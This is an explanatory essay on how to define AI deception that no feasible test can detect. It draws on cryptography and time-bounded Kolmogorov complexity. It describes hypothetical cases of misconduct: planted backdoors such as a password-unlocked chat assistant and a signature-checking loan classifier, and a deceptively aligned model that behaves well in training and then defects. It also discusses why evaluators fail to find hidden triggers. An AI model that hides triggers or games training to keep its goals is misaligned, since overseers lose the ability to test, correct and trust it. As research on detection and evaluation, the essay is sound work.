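# Defining deception that no feasible test can detect

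## What would it mean for no feasible test to detect deception?

Undetectable deception is the hypothetical case in which a machine-learning model behaves badly on some inputs and no test that could realistically be run can reveal this in advance. Developers and auditors test a model mostly by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. Hilton points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current alignment techniques work well for average behaviour on inputs like those in training but give few guarantees about the worst case. The theory of undetectable deception is about models for which the usual remedy, more testing, would not help. Most of the theory comes from cryptography, where researchers have spent decades making information easy to use for the holder of a key and useless to everybody else. It also draws on the study of Kolmogorov complexity, which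 is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. When that program must finish within a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity has close links to cryptography.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on customer records held back from training, and its accuracy matches what the company promised. But the company has built in a mechanism that approves any application containing a secret pattern. On the side, it sells a "profile-cleaning" service that gets a loan approved by changing a few of the least significant bits of the requested amount. Real applications almost never contain the pattern by accident,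 so spot checks on real customers will not find it.

A chat assistant could work the same way, with a secret password in place of the altered loan amount. It would refuse any dangerous request unless the request contained the password. If the password were 128 random bits, an evaluator who had made a billion guesses per second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about a trillionth of the possibilities.

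### Models, evaluators and access

A model is both a function, which assigns an output to each input, and a string of weights, the numbers set during training. Many different strings compute the same function, but the differences between them can matter. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same output on every input but does not change under further gradient descent, the standard training method. Testing outputs therefore cannot reveal which of the two networks can still learn.

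An evaluator is any person or program that tests a model, and the theory treats it as an algorithm with a limited running time. With unlimited time, it could run the model on every possible input and find any password. By convention, an algorithm is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the security parameter, which sets the size of the problem (the length of the password, say). This convention is crude, because an algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as feasible although nobody could run it. A guarantee against all polynomial-time evaluators therefore covers many that could never be run. But a statement about growth implies nothing about any particular n, so for a real model one has to name a budget of steps instead.

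An evaluator's access also limits what it can learn. An evaluator with sample access sees the model's behaviour only on inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution, as the bank does with its held-back records. Goldwasser and colleagues define a still weaker version, in which the evaluator sees only averages such as the expected error. If triggers make up a fraction p of ordinary inputs, then N independent samples contain no triggers with probability (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). If p is one in a million, three million samples will include a trigger about 95% of the time, but if p is 2^(−128), no feasible number of samples is likely to include one.

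With query access, also called black-box access, the evaluator picks the inputs and can base each choice on earlier answers. A red team working through a company's programming interface has this kind of access. With weight access, or white-box access, the evaluator also has the full description of the model. An evaluator with weight access can immediately read a password stored in readable form in the weights, but no feasible number of queries would reveal it.

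### Deceptive alignment and backdoors

In AI safety, "deception" often refers to deceptive alignment, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper considers a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the objective that training rewards. Deceptive alignment requires that the goal extend across updates to the weights, that the model represent the fact that training selects for a certain objective, and that it expect the threat of modification to end. Scoring well in training then helps the model keep its goal intact.

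Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training. If the robot goes to B during training, it is corrected and goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A in both training episodes and to B in the remaining three. Hubinger and colleagues call this switch from A to B "defection".

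This definition is hard to use in a theory of testing because it refers to goals, which an evaluator does not observe. In the same paper's example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does, so a model that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamp light. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, tries to make deceptive alignment precise while keeping the goal in the definition. On Young's account, a deceptive system's behaviour carries much less information about its actual goal when somebody is observing than when nobody is. But Young grants that evaluators see only the observed behaviour, where a deceptive system can look the same as one that has innocently drifted to a wrong goal.

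"Deception" here means that a model behaves well on the inputs an evaluator can reach and badly on others. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about intent. It therefore covers the loan classifier, which has no goals in any interesting sense, and excludes a model with hostile goals that would behave well on every input. Some readers will find that exclusion strange. Someone also has to specify from outside which behaviour is bad. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, note that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a language model switch languages. This is mechanically similar to a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. They conclude that a defender has to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

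A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, but nearly the same on ordinary ones. In cryptographic backdoors, the person who plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that makes triggers easy to produce. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes backdoors for functions that output 0 or 1. Let f be the original function, g the backdoored one, t the trigger and D the distribution of ordinary inputs. Then g(t) ≠ f(t), but g differs from f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D.

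That is close to a description of a deceptively aligned model too, and the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out the correspondence. (The Center is the research group at which Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors did this work.)

| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original model | f |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model | g |
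| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger | t |
| Training distribution | Ordinary inputs | D |

Comparing deceptive alignment to backdoors is attractive because backdoors come with definitions and theorems, which deceptive alignment mostly lacks. The Alignment Research Center openly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that ordinary training is not an attacker. Somebody plants a backdoor on purpose, but a deceptively aligned model, if one ever arises, comes out of ordinary training, so the analogy treats training as an attacker. An attacker without constraints always wins, and any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues require the trigger to be chosen at random, after the attacker has fixed f and before the attacker chooses g. Training has no such constraint, since a deceptive model's trigger would depend on how the model itself processes clues about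 its situation.

A proof that a defender can beat the attacker applies to deceptive alignment only if training happens to satisfy the constraint on the attacker. A proof that the defender loses shows that bad models exist, but not whether gradient descent would ever reach one. The defender may also do better in practice than in the formal problem, because a developer can watch the whole training run. Christiano and colleagues point out that in their impossibility result, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger.

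A backdoor also has an owner who can trigger it, whereas a deceptively aligned model may not have one. Without an owner, the model's trigger matters only if it happens to appear during deployment. The trigger could be, for example, a document that some authority will sign next year, which no evaluator can forge today. But this is an extra requirement that the cryptographic constructions do not have to meet.

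### The cryptographic vocabulary

Suppose an evaluator receives a model and has to guess whether it came from an honest trainer or a backdooring one. The evaluator's advantage is the probability that it answers "backdoored" when the model is backdoored, minus the probability that it does so when the model is clean. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below one over every polynomial in n. So 2^(−n) is negligible and 1/n^10 is not, even though 1/n^10 is the smaller of the two until n reaches 59. The standard is this demanding because an evaluator can repeat its test on many models from the same source. With an advantage of one in a thousand, it can become nearly certain about the source after examining roughly a million models, but with a negligible advantage, no feasible number of models is enough.

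Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible algorithm has only negligible advantage in telling them apart. With a good cipher, for example, encrypted photographs are indistinguishable from encrypted noise of the same length. Because indistinguishability is a relation between distributions, calling one particular model indistinguishable makes no sense without a benign distribution to compare it with, meaning the distribution of models that honest training would produce.

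A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random output. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. A laptop can do this in microseconds, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, such as 256 bits, into a long string, such as a gigabyte, that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. This generator has at most 2^256 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all gigabyte strings. An evaluator with unlimited time could try every seed and find that the string came from the generator, so the string passes as random only because the evaluator's time is limited.

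A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. A phone accepts a software update after checking the manufacturer's signature, which an attacker cannot forge. Valid pairs of message and signature are rare and easy to recognise, but infeasible to produce without the secret key. Someone planting a backdoor would want its triggers to have the same properties, and Goldwasser and colleagues build one of their backdoors by putting the signature check inside the model.

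Any one-way function is enough to build a signature scheme, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and beliefs about how hard a problem is sometimes turn out to be wrong. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an attack made public in July 2026 roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. In October, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take had been refuted.

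### Hidden presence and hidden trigger

A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. It has hidden presence if no feasible evaluator can tell that the model has a backdoor, and a hidden trigger if no feasible evaluator can produce an input that sets off the bad behaviour.

The password example shows how detecting a hidden mechanism differs from finding its password. If the weights hold the password in readable form and the model compares it with the input, anyone who reads the weights finds both. If the weights instead hold only the output of a one-way function applied to the password, and the model applies the same function to each input before comparing, a reader still sees a strange comparison that no honest model would contain, but can't recover the password. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, who can reject it for containing an unexplained password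 check, but not for someone who has to find out what the model does when given the password.

The signature backdoor behaves like the second version. Someone who reads the weights can inspect the checking circuit directly, as Choi and Wu (2026) note in *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes from a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that even this reader cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. Their triggers stay hidden from a defender who has the weights, though *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

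Conversely, a backdoor's presence can be hidden even when harmful inputs can be found. In another construction, Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with the random numbers that a training algorithm uses, and the resulting weights are indistinguishable from honest ones under a standard assumption. But in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key-holder at producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model goes wrong. An evaluator can therefore find such inputs, but finding them does not show whether anyone tampered with the model. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a construction, for a restricted class of networks, that hides both the backdoor's presence and its trigger.

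Hidden presence implies hidden trigger whenever honest models have no bad inputs that a feasible search can find. Suppose some feasible search finds triggers in backdoored models and almost never finds bad behaviour in honest ones. Then running the search and answering "backdoored" if it succeeds is a feasible test for presence. Real classifiers have adversarial examples and real assistants have jailbreaks (prompts that get past their refusals), so evaluators cannot count on the condition in practice. For an evaluator who can only query the model, there is almost no distinction between the two properties, because if the backdoored model matches the original everywhere except on triggers, the only way to notice a difference is to hit a trigger.

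Hughes and colleagues encountered this distinction in experiments. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models, using base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and gave the defender the weights and the type of misbehaviour but no training data. They could easily tell that something about the models was odd, but struggled to recover the planted trigger consistently. A standard gradient-guided search for prompts recovered it 0% of the time, and a method that also used second derivatives recovered it 42% of the time. These triggers are still not hidden in the sense above, because the gradient-guided search found many prompts other than the planted trigger that produced the forbidden behaviour.

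*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) adds two further tasks for a defender: removing the behaviour without identifying the trigger, and reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. For backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training data, Kaneko proves that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The defenders in Hughes and colleagues' experiments had no labelled examples of triggers, so their failures are compatible with the theorem. Those failures probably reflect missing examples and weak search methods more than anything like the difficulty of forging a signature.

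## What do Kolmogorov complexity and randomness measure under a time limit?

Cryptographic indistinguishability relates distributions, so it does not apply to a single model. Kolmogorov complexity applies to individual strings, including the string of bits that makes up a model's weights. If somebody has hidden structure in a string, one would expect a program shorter than the string to produce it by exploiting that structure. Mathematicians developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s for observers with unlimited time. Much of the theory fails when the observer's time is limited, and this failure matters for hidden backdoors.

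### Shortest programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, and so do the first million binary digits of π. For a million coin flips, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, shows that K(x) is at most n + 2 log n + c for a string of n bits, where logarithms are to base 2, c is a constant, and the 2 log n term covers the bits that mark where the string ends.

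Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This result, the invariance theorem, holds because a universal machine can run programs written for any other machine once it has a description of that machine, so the constant is the length of such a description. It can be thousands of bits, so K is informative about long strings but nearly meaningless for a string as short as a 128-bit password.

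Most strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

No program computes K. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest one that has halted with output x so far, which gives an upper bound on K(x) that never rises. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will eventually halt with output x.

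Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that high complexity is also impossible to prove for any particular string. Suppose a formal theory proves only true statements, a computer can list its proofs one after another, and one of them shows that "K(x) is greater than one million" for some particular x. Then a program could go through the proofs in order, stop at the first with a conclusion of this form, and print the string in it. This program needs a description of the theory and about 20 bits for the number one million. If the whole program is 5,000 bits long, the printed string has complexity at most 5,000, which contradicts what the theory proved. So each such theory has a threshold L for which it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string, although nearly all long strings satisfy it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts L at no more than a few thousand on typical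 machines.

### Passing every test

A low K(x) can also be grounds for suspicion. Gács gives an example from Leonid Levin in which a country's ruling party gets over 99 percent of the vote in 30 consecutive elections, and in every second election the third digit of its share is the corresponding digit of π. Fair elections would produce any particular sequence of 30 third digits with the same probability, 10^(−30), so the improbability of this one is not evidence of fraud. Somebody who had bet on π beforehand would have won at odds of 10^15 to one, but nobody would have thought to place that bet.

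Kolmogorov's way out is to place all the simple bets in advance. There are few short descriptions, so a gambler can divide one dollar among all of them, give the shorter ones more, and still have a useful amount riding on π. If P is the distribution that the government claims, the payoff on an outcome x is 2 to the power d(x), where

d(x) = −log P(x) − K(x).

This exponent, written d(x), is the randomness deficiency of x, the number of bits by which x is simpler than a typical outcome of P. If x really comes from P, the chance that d(x) exceeds k is below 2^(−k). In the election example, the 15 predictable digits give a deficiency of about 50 bits minus the length of a program that computes π. In most programming languages such a program is longer than 50 bits, so 30 elections would not quite be enough evidence against the government, though 3,000 would. For a suspect model, P would be the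 benign distribution.

Deficiency can also be defined using statistical tests. A test gives each string a score, and at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the draws from P may score above k. A test can check for anything, such as a run of zeros at the start or a pattern in the odd positions. Gács works out a test for an unequal number of zeros and ones. A million-bit string with 51% ones scores about 269 on this test, and coin flips would score that high with probability below 2^(−269).

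In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every effective test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. A test is effective if a computer can list the strings that score above any given level. The definition needs this restriction because for every sequence y there is a test that rejects only y, so no infinite sequence would pass every possible test.

With no time limit, the two definitions of deficiency nearly agree. Suppose an n-bit string x scores above k on some test for coin flips. Fewer than 2^(n−k) strings score that high, so n − k bits are enough to give x's position in a list of them. A program that contains the test and the position can rebuild the list and pick out x. For the string with 51% ones, 20 bits give the number of ones, and about 999,711 more give the position among strings with that many ones. The saving is again about 269 bits,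 before allowing for the length of the program.

Conversely, short descriptions give a test that assigns each string x of length n the score n − K(x). By the counting argument, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of strings score above k, and a computer can list them by waiting for short programs to halt. Gács proves that no other test of essentially this kind can score a string more than a constant above its deficiency d(x). The constant is roughly the length of the shortest programs for the test and for P. So a string passes every simple test if it has no short description, while one with a very short description fails at least one.

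### What unlimited time leaves out

Both halves of this equivalence can require an infeasible amount of time. Rebuilding the list can mean going through all 2^n strings, and waiting for short programs to halt can take longer than any bound one could compute in advance. A true theorem about K may therefore have no bearing on a real evaluator. *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* (Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2021) proves that every learning algorithm can be deceived by sufficiently large datasets into accepting a model that is too simple. "Sufficiently large" here means larger than a value of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so the threshold is probably beyond any dataset that anyone could store.

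*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies Chaitin's theorem to AI safety. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, made up of the input, the system's output and a formal policy, and asks whether a formal theory can prove that the output complies with the policy. The main theorem is that a sound theory whose proofs a computer can list cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. As in Chaitin's argument, a program that searched for such a proof and printed x would be short enough to contradict K(x) > n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity, however much computing power it has.

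The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The theory cannot prove the second half of the statement, that K(x) exceeds n, and could not prove it even without the first half. Nobody certifying safety needs the second half. For example, a policy of a kind Hasan discusses requires a car to be able to stop before the nearest obstacle in its sensor data. Checking this takes some arithmetic on a few distances and speeds, and the written-out arithmetic is a proof of compliance. If somebody appends a million bits of sensor noise to the input, K(x) goes up by about a million, but the only change to the check is the extra reading.

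If an algorithm can decide whether x complies, any theory strong enough to follow the algorithm's steps can prove compliance for every compliant x. Hasan nearly grants this by recommending that each output carry its own proof of correctness, which a verifier can check efficiently. But if one fixed procedure can check those proofs, it is a fixed verifier of the kind that the conclusion rules out. Real incompleteness does arise for policies that no algorithm can decide, such as "this program will never do X, however long it runs", but it arises from undecidability, regardless of how much information x contains.

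Whether a hidden trigger exists is usually decidable too, since an evaluator with unlimited computation could try every input, and a theory that proves basic arithmetic could in principle prove the answer. The only obstacle is that nobody can carry out the computation, so a definition of undetectable deception has to account for computing time.

K allows unlimited computing time, so it is still suitable for proving limits that more computing would not lift. For example, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have a short explanation that is completely faithful to its behaviour. Up to small terms, the length of the explanation plus a measure of the system's prediction error is at least the average complexity of the correct output given the input. If no short explanation exists even for a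 reader with unlimited time, none exists for a reader with limited time. K is unsuitable when the evaluator's only difficulty is having too little computing power.

### Adding a clock

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. It is never less than K(x), and it falls towards K(x) as t grows. Using it requires choosing t beforehand. Levin's complexity Kt(x), which does not require this choice, is the minimum, over all programs that output x, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives current versions of both definitions and conditional versions such as K^t(x | y), in which the program also receives a string y.

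The password from the previous section shows how the measures differ. Suppose the weights hold only y, the output of a one-way function applied to a 128-bit password x, and that no method recovers x faster than guessing. With unlimited time, a short program can try every password until one gives y, so K(x | y) is a small constant. That search does not finish within a feasible number of steps, so the program has to contain the password, and K^t(x | y) is about 128. Kt(x | y) is also about 128 plus a constant, whichever of the two programs is used. The searching program is short but takes about 2^128 steps, which adds 128, and the program that contains the password is fast but 128 bits longer.

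Levin's Kt counts each doubling of running time as one extra bit of program length. This is the natural weighting for a search, because running all programs in parallel, with each program's share of the time halving for every extra bit of length, produces x after about 2^Kt(x) steps.

Unlike K, K^t is computable, since one can try every program up to a given length for t steps each, but the number of programs grows exponentially with that length. Deciding whether K^t(x) is at most s belongs to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to verify. Given a suitable program, one can run it for t steps and check that it outputs x. Goldberg and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem on every input. Nobody knows whether it is among the hardest problems in NP. For Kt, the best known algorithm takes exponential time, but nobody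 has proved that computing it is infeasible.

The choice of programming language also matters more under a time limit. Changing the language adds a constant number of bits in the unbounded theory, but under a time limit it also increases the running time. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) gives a logarithmic factor for this increase, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) states the theorem with a polynomial slowdown. Neither affects what counts as polynomial time, but for a real model with a stated budget of steps, K^t is well defined only once someone specifies the machine.

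Other familiar laws fail altogether under a time limit. One is the symmetry of information, which says that the information in a pair of strings is the information in one plus the information in the other given the first, up to a small error, whichever string comes first. Goldberg and colleagues report that this law fails in general for time-bounded complexity. Take two large random primes and their product. A program given the primes can multiply them to get the product, so it needs no extra bits. A program given the product needs extra bits as a hint to find the primes, unless it has time to factor. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) surveys variants in which programs may use random bits, which researchers introduced partly to recover some of the properties lost under a time limit.

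### Depth

If K describes all the structure in a string and K^t describes the structure that a program can exploit in t steps, then the difference between them looks like a measure of hidden structure. Antunes and colleagues study this quantity, the computational depth

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x).

Computational depth is based on Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is the time needed to produce a string from a program close to the shortest one. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a book on number theory. Its theorems all follow from a few definitions, so the book has low Kolmogorov complexity, but reproducing it from those definitions takes a very long time. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because the shortest program is essentially one that lists them, and printing a list is fast.

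Antunes and colleagues show that depth^t(x) is the randomness deficiency of x relative to weighting each string z by 2^(−K^t(z)). A deep string is therefore much simpler than it appears to anyone who considers only fast programs.

Neither logical depth nor K^t picks out strings whose structure is hard to find, although depth seems well suited to undetectable backdoors. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reproduces a passage in which depth is supposed to reflect the work required to expose a string's "buried redundancy", and a planted backdoor that no feasible evaluator can find would seem to be a clear example of that.

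### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

AES-128 is a widely used cipher that encrypts 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key. It can be used to build a pseudorandom generator whose seed is a randomly chosen key. The generator encrypts the integers from 1 to 7,813 with that key, joins the results and keeps the first million bits. Real software uses much the same method. Finzi and colleagues describe how Jax, a machine learning library, produces its random numbers by encrypting successive integers with a different cipher.

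The seed and a program for the generator form a short description of the resulting string, so K(x) is at most 128 + c, where c is the length of the program. For a real cipher, c might be around ten thousand bits, which is far more than the seed but only about 1% of the string. The program is also fast. If it takes ten million steps, then K^t(x) is at most 128 + c for every t above ten million, and Levin's Kt(x) is at most about 152 + c.

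Without a time limit, the theory counts the string as almost as far from random as a string can be. Its deficiency relative to coin flips is at least about a million minus (128 + c), and coin flips would reach such a value with probability around 2^(−990,000). Gács says that pseudorandom sequences are not random, since they have very low complexity.

An evaluator with limited computing time, however, cannot tell this string from coin flips by any known method. Trying every seed is as infeasible as guessing the 128-bit password. Researchers may still find better attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to find a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one, and that the attack does not affect systems in use.

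If the generator is secure, the string passes every feasible test, including tests that nobody designed as tests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices and runs quickly on average. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with the generator's bits than with coin flips, timing it would be a feasible way to tell the two apart. No such test exists for a secure generator, so quicksort must run about equally fast with either.

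No single output of the generator passes every feasible test, because a test with the right seed written into it would reject that output immediately. The guarantee applies when the seed is drawn at random, independently of the test. Any feasible test then rejects the generator's output about as often as it rejects coin flips, which is rare by the definition of a test.

| Measure | A million coin flips | A million bits from a 128-bit seed |
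|---|---|---|
| K | about 1,000,000 | at most 128 + c |
| K^t, for t above ten million steps | about 1,000,000 | at most 128 + c |
| Kt | about 1,000,000 | at most about 152 + c |
| Depth | close to 0 | at most about c |
| Deficiency (unlimited time) | close to 0 | about 1,000,000 − 128 − c |
| Rejected by a feasible test | rarely | about as rarely |

A short, fast program produces the generator's output, but finding that program from the output means searching for the seed, so low K^t does not make a string detectable. Consider a test that rejects every million-bit string with K^t(x) below half a million. It almost never rejects coin flips and always rejects the generator's output, but it takes too long to run. With a fast way to compute K^t on every string, this test would break every pseudorandom generator. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves a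 stronger connection, that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is hard to compute on typical strings.

Depth doesn't single out the string either, because K^t(x) and K(x) are both small. For a typical seed, K(x) cannot be much below 128, since different seeds give different strings and there are too few shorter programs to produce them all. The depth is therefore at most about c. The string's structure is hidden in a different sense from Bennett's. His depth measures the work of producing the string from a short description, which is trivial for a generator, whereas an evaluator has to recover the description from the string.

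Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does treat the generator's output as random. They consider programs that can, within a time limit, both sample from a distribution and compute the probability of any given string. For a random source, they pick the program that minimises its own length plus the expected value of log 1/P(X), where X is the source's output and P(X) is the probability the program assigns to it. The source's time-bounded entropy is that expected value for the chosen program. They prove that if a generator with n output bits is secure against polynomial-time tests with advantage ε, its time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, which is close to the maximum. Its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

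The important difference between time-bounded entropy and K^t is that time-bounded entropy requires a program to compute probabilities. A program that contains the seed can easily produce the generator's output. But to assign high probability to the outputs from all possible seeds, a program would have to recognise pseudorandom strings, which is what an evaluator has to do. However, time-bounded entropy is defined for a source, not a single string, so handling pseudorandomness correctly has meant going back to distributions.

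### Compressing and betting come apart

Researchers have used infinite sequences to study whether the disagreement between K^t and feasible testing depends on the example's particular numbers or on how the two are defined. Additive constants like c no longer matter for infinite sequences, and both kinds of deficiency become rates, the amount of information per bit.

The compression rate of a sequence is the lower limit, as n grows, of K^t of its first n bits divided by n, where t can be any polynomial in n. The definition uses a lower limit because the ratio may keep fluctuating. The testing rate is defined by a game in which a bettor starts with one dollar and bets on each bit before seeing it. In a fair game, the average of the bettor's capital after a 0 and after a 1 equals the capital before the bet. In a taxed game with parameter s below 1, that average is only 2^(s−1) times the capital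 before the bet, so a lower s means a higher tax. The testing rate, called the polynomial-time dimension of the sequence, is the lowest s at which some polynomial-time bettor can still increase their capital without bound.

If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the others are coin flips, a program needs to store only half the bits, so the compression rate is 1/2. In the fair game, a bettor who stakes everything on each predictable bit and nothing on the others has a capital of 2^(n/2) after n bits. The tax reduces this to 2^((s − 1/2)n), which grows without limit if s is above 1/2. No strategy does better on a typical sequence of this kind, so the dimension is also 1/2.

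The two rates agree for every sequence if there is no time limit. They also agree for finite-state machines, and for programs and bettors restricted to polynomial memory. One reason to expect agreement for polynomial memory is that trying every seed takes exponential time but very little memory. For polynomial time, Hitchcock and Vinodchandran showed in 2004 that the dimension is always at least the compression rate, because a successful betting strategy can be used to compress the sequence. They left open whether the two are equal.

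*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) proves that dimension and compression rate can differ if one-way functions exist. In that case, for any ε above 0, some sequence has a dimension that exceeds its compression rate by at least 1 − ε, which is nearly the largest gap possible because both lie between 0 and 1. Such a sequence can be compressed to almost nothing using programs that run in polynomial time, yet no polynomial-time bettor can exploit more than a trace of its structure.

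The construction repeats the seed example at ever larger scales. One-way functions give pseudorandom generators that can stretch a seed of sN bits into N bits, for any fixed s between 0 and 1. Nandakumar and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and fill each block with the generator's output from a fresh seed. A program that contains the seeds can reproduce the sequence quickly, which keeps the compression rate low.

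Suppose a polynomial-time bettor could get rich on these sequences despite the tax. We could then test whether a block of N bits came from the generator or from coin flips by checking whether the bettor's capital, converted to the fair game, grows by a factor exponential in N. On coin flips, the probability of such growth is exponentially small, because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. Nandakumar and colleagues show that on the generator's output, for infinitely many N, it happens for at least a fraction 1/m² of the seeds, where m is roughly the logarithm of N. That is far more than a negligible advantage, so the bettor would break the generator.

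They also prove a partial converse. Suppose sequences can be feasibly sampled from few random bits, and feasible bettors still fail on almost all of these sequences at tax levels where the short seeds should let them win. Then there are functions that are one-way at infinitely many input lengths. The gap between compressing and betting is therefore nearly equivalent to the existence of cryptography, and a better definition of K^t could not close it without giving up something that cryptographers rely on.

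Low K^t would be a poor warning sign in a suspect model, even if an evaluator could compute it. Honest trainers also take their random numbers from a short seed, so the training code and seed are a short description of an honest model's weights given the training data, provided that t is large enough to cover the whole training run. A trainer who plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, as in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, can generate the tampered numbers from a short seed and a secret key, so K^t relative to the training data would be small for both models.

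## Can undetectable deception be defined precisely?

Outputs of a secure pseudorandom generator pass every feasible test only in the sense that each test rejects few of them. The same qualification applies to deceptive models, which makes undetectability hard to define for a single model. One could define it by comparing models with planted deception to honestly trained ones, limiting the tests a model has to pass, measuring how hard it is to find a trigger, or measuring the model's computational depth. Only the first is an established definition. The other three combine established parts in new ways, and no published definition of undetectable deception seems to use them.

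### Tests that contain the answer

No model would count as undetectably deceptive if the definition required it to have a trigger and pass every feasible test. If the trigger is a 128-bit password, one feasible test is to enter that password and reject the model if it then misbehaves. This test is short, uses a single query and almost never rejects an honest model. An evaluator who doesn't know the password can't write this test, but it still counts because the definition covers every feasible test that exists, whether or not anyone could write it.

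Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. Many systems rely on collisions (two inputs with the same output) being infeasible to find. But there are more inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and for any fixed hash function some short, fast program prints one. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, concludes that people who call a hash function collision resistant mean that there is "no efficient algorithm known to man" for finding a collision, which does not look like a mathematical statement.

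Rogaway's solution is to prove explicit reductions instead of asserting that collisions are hard to find. Such a reduction gives a procedure for turning any method of breaking a protocol into a method of finding collisions. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues fits this pattern. It activates only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who finds a trigger without the secret key has forged a signature. This is a meaningful claim about one fixed model, but it doesn't give a general definition, because we can make this claim only when somebody built the model around a problem that people have already tried hard to solve.

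Theorists more often fix the attacker first and then draw the hash function at random from a large family, so the attacker's program cannot already contain the answer. Rogaway finds this artificial for SHA-1, which the US standards agency NIST published as one fixed algorithm and never claimed to have drawn from a family. Random draws are more natural for models, because training uses random numbers and someone who plants a backdoor can choose its password at random. They are less natural for a model that became deceptive through ordinary training, since its trigger might be a news event that nobody drew at random.

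Rogaway also notes that fixed hash functions cause no trouble in asymptotic theory if the attacker is a single program that has to work for every output length, because such a program can't contain infinitely many answers. A real model has only one size, though, so this doesn't help define undetectable deception for real models.

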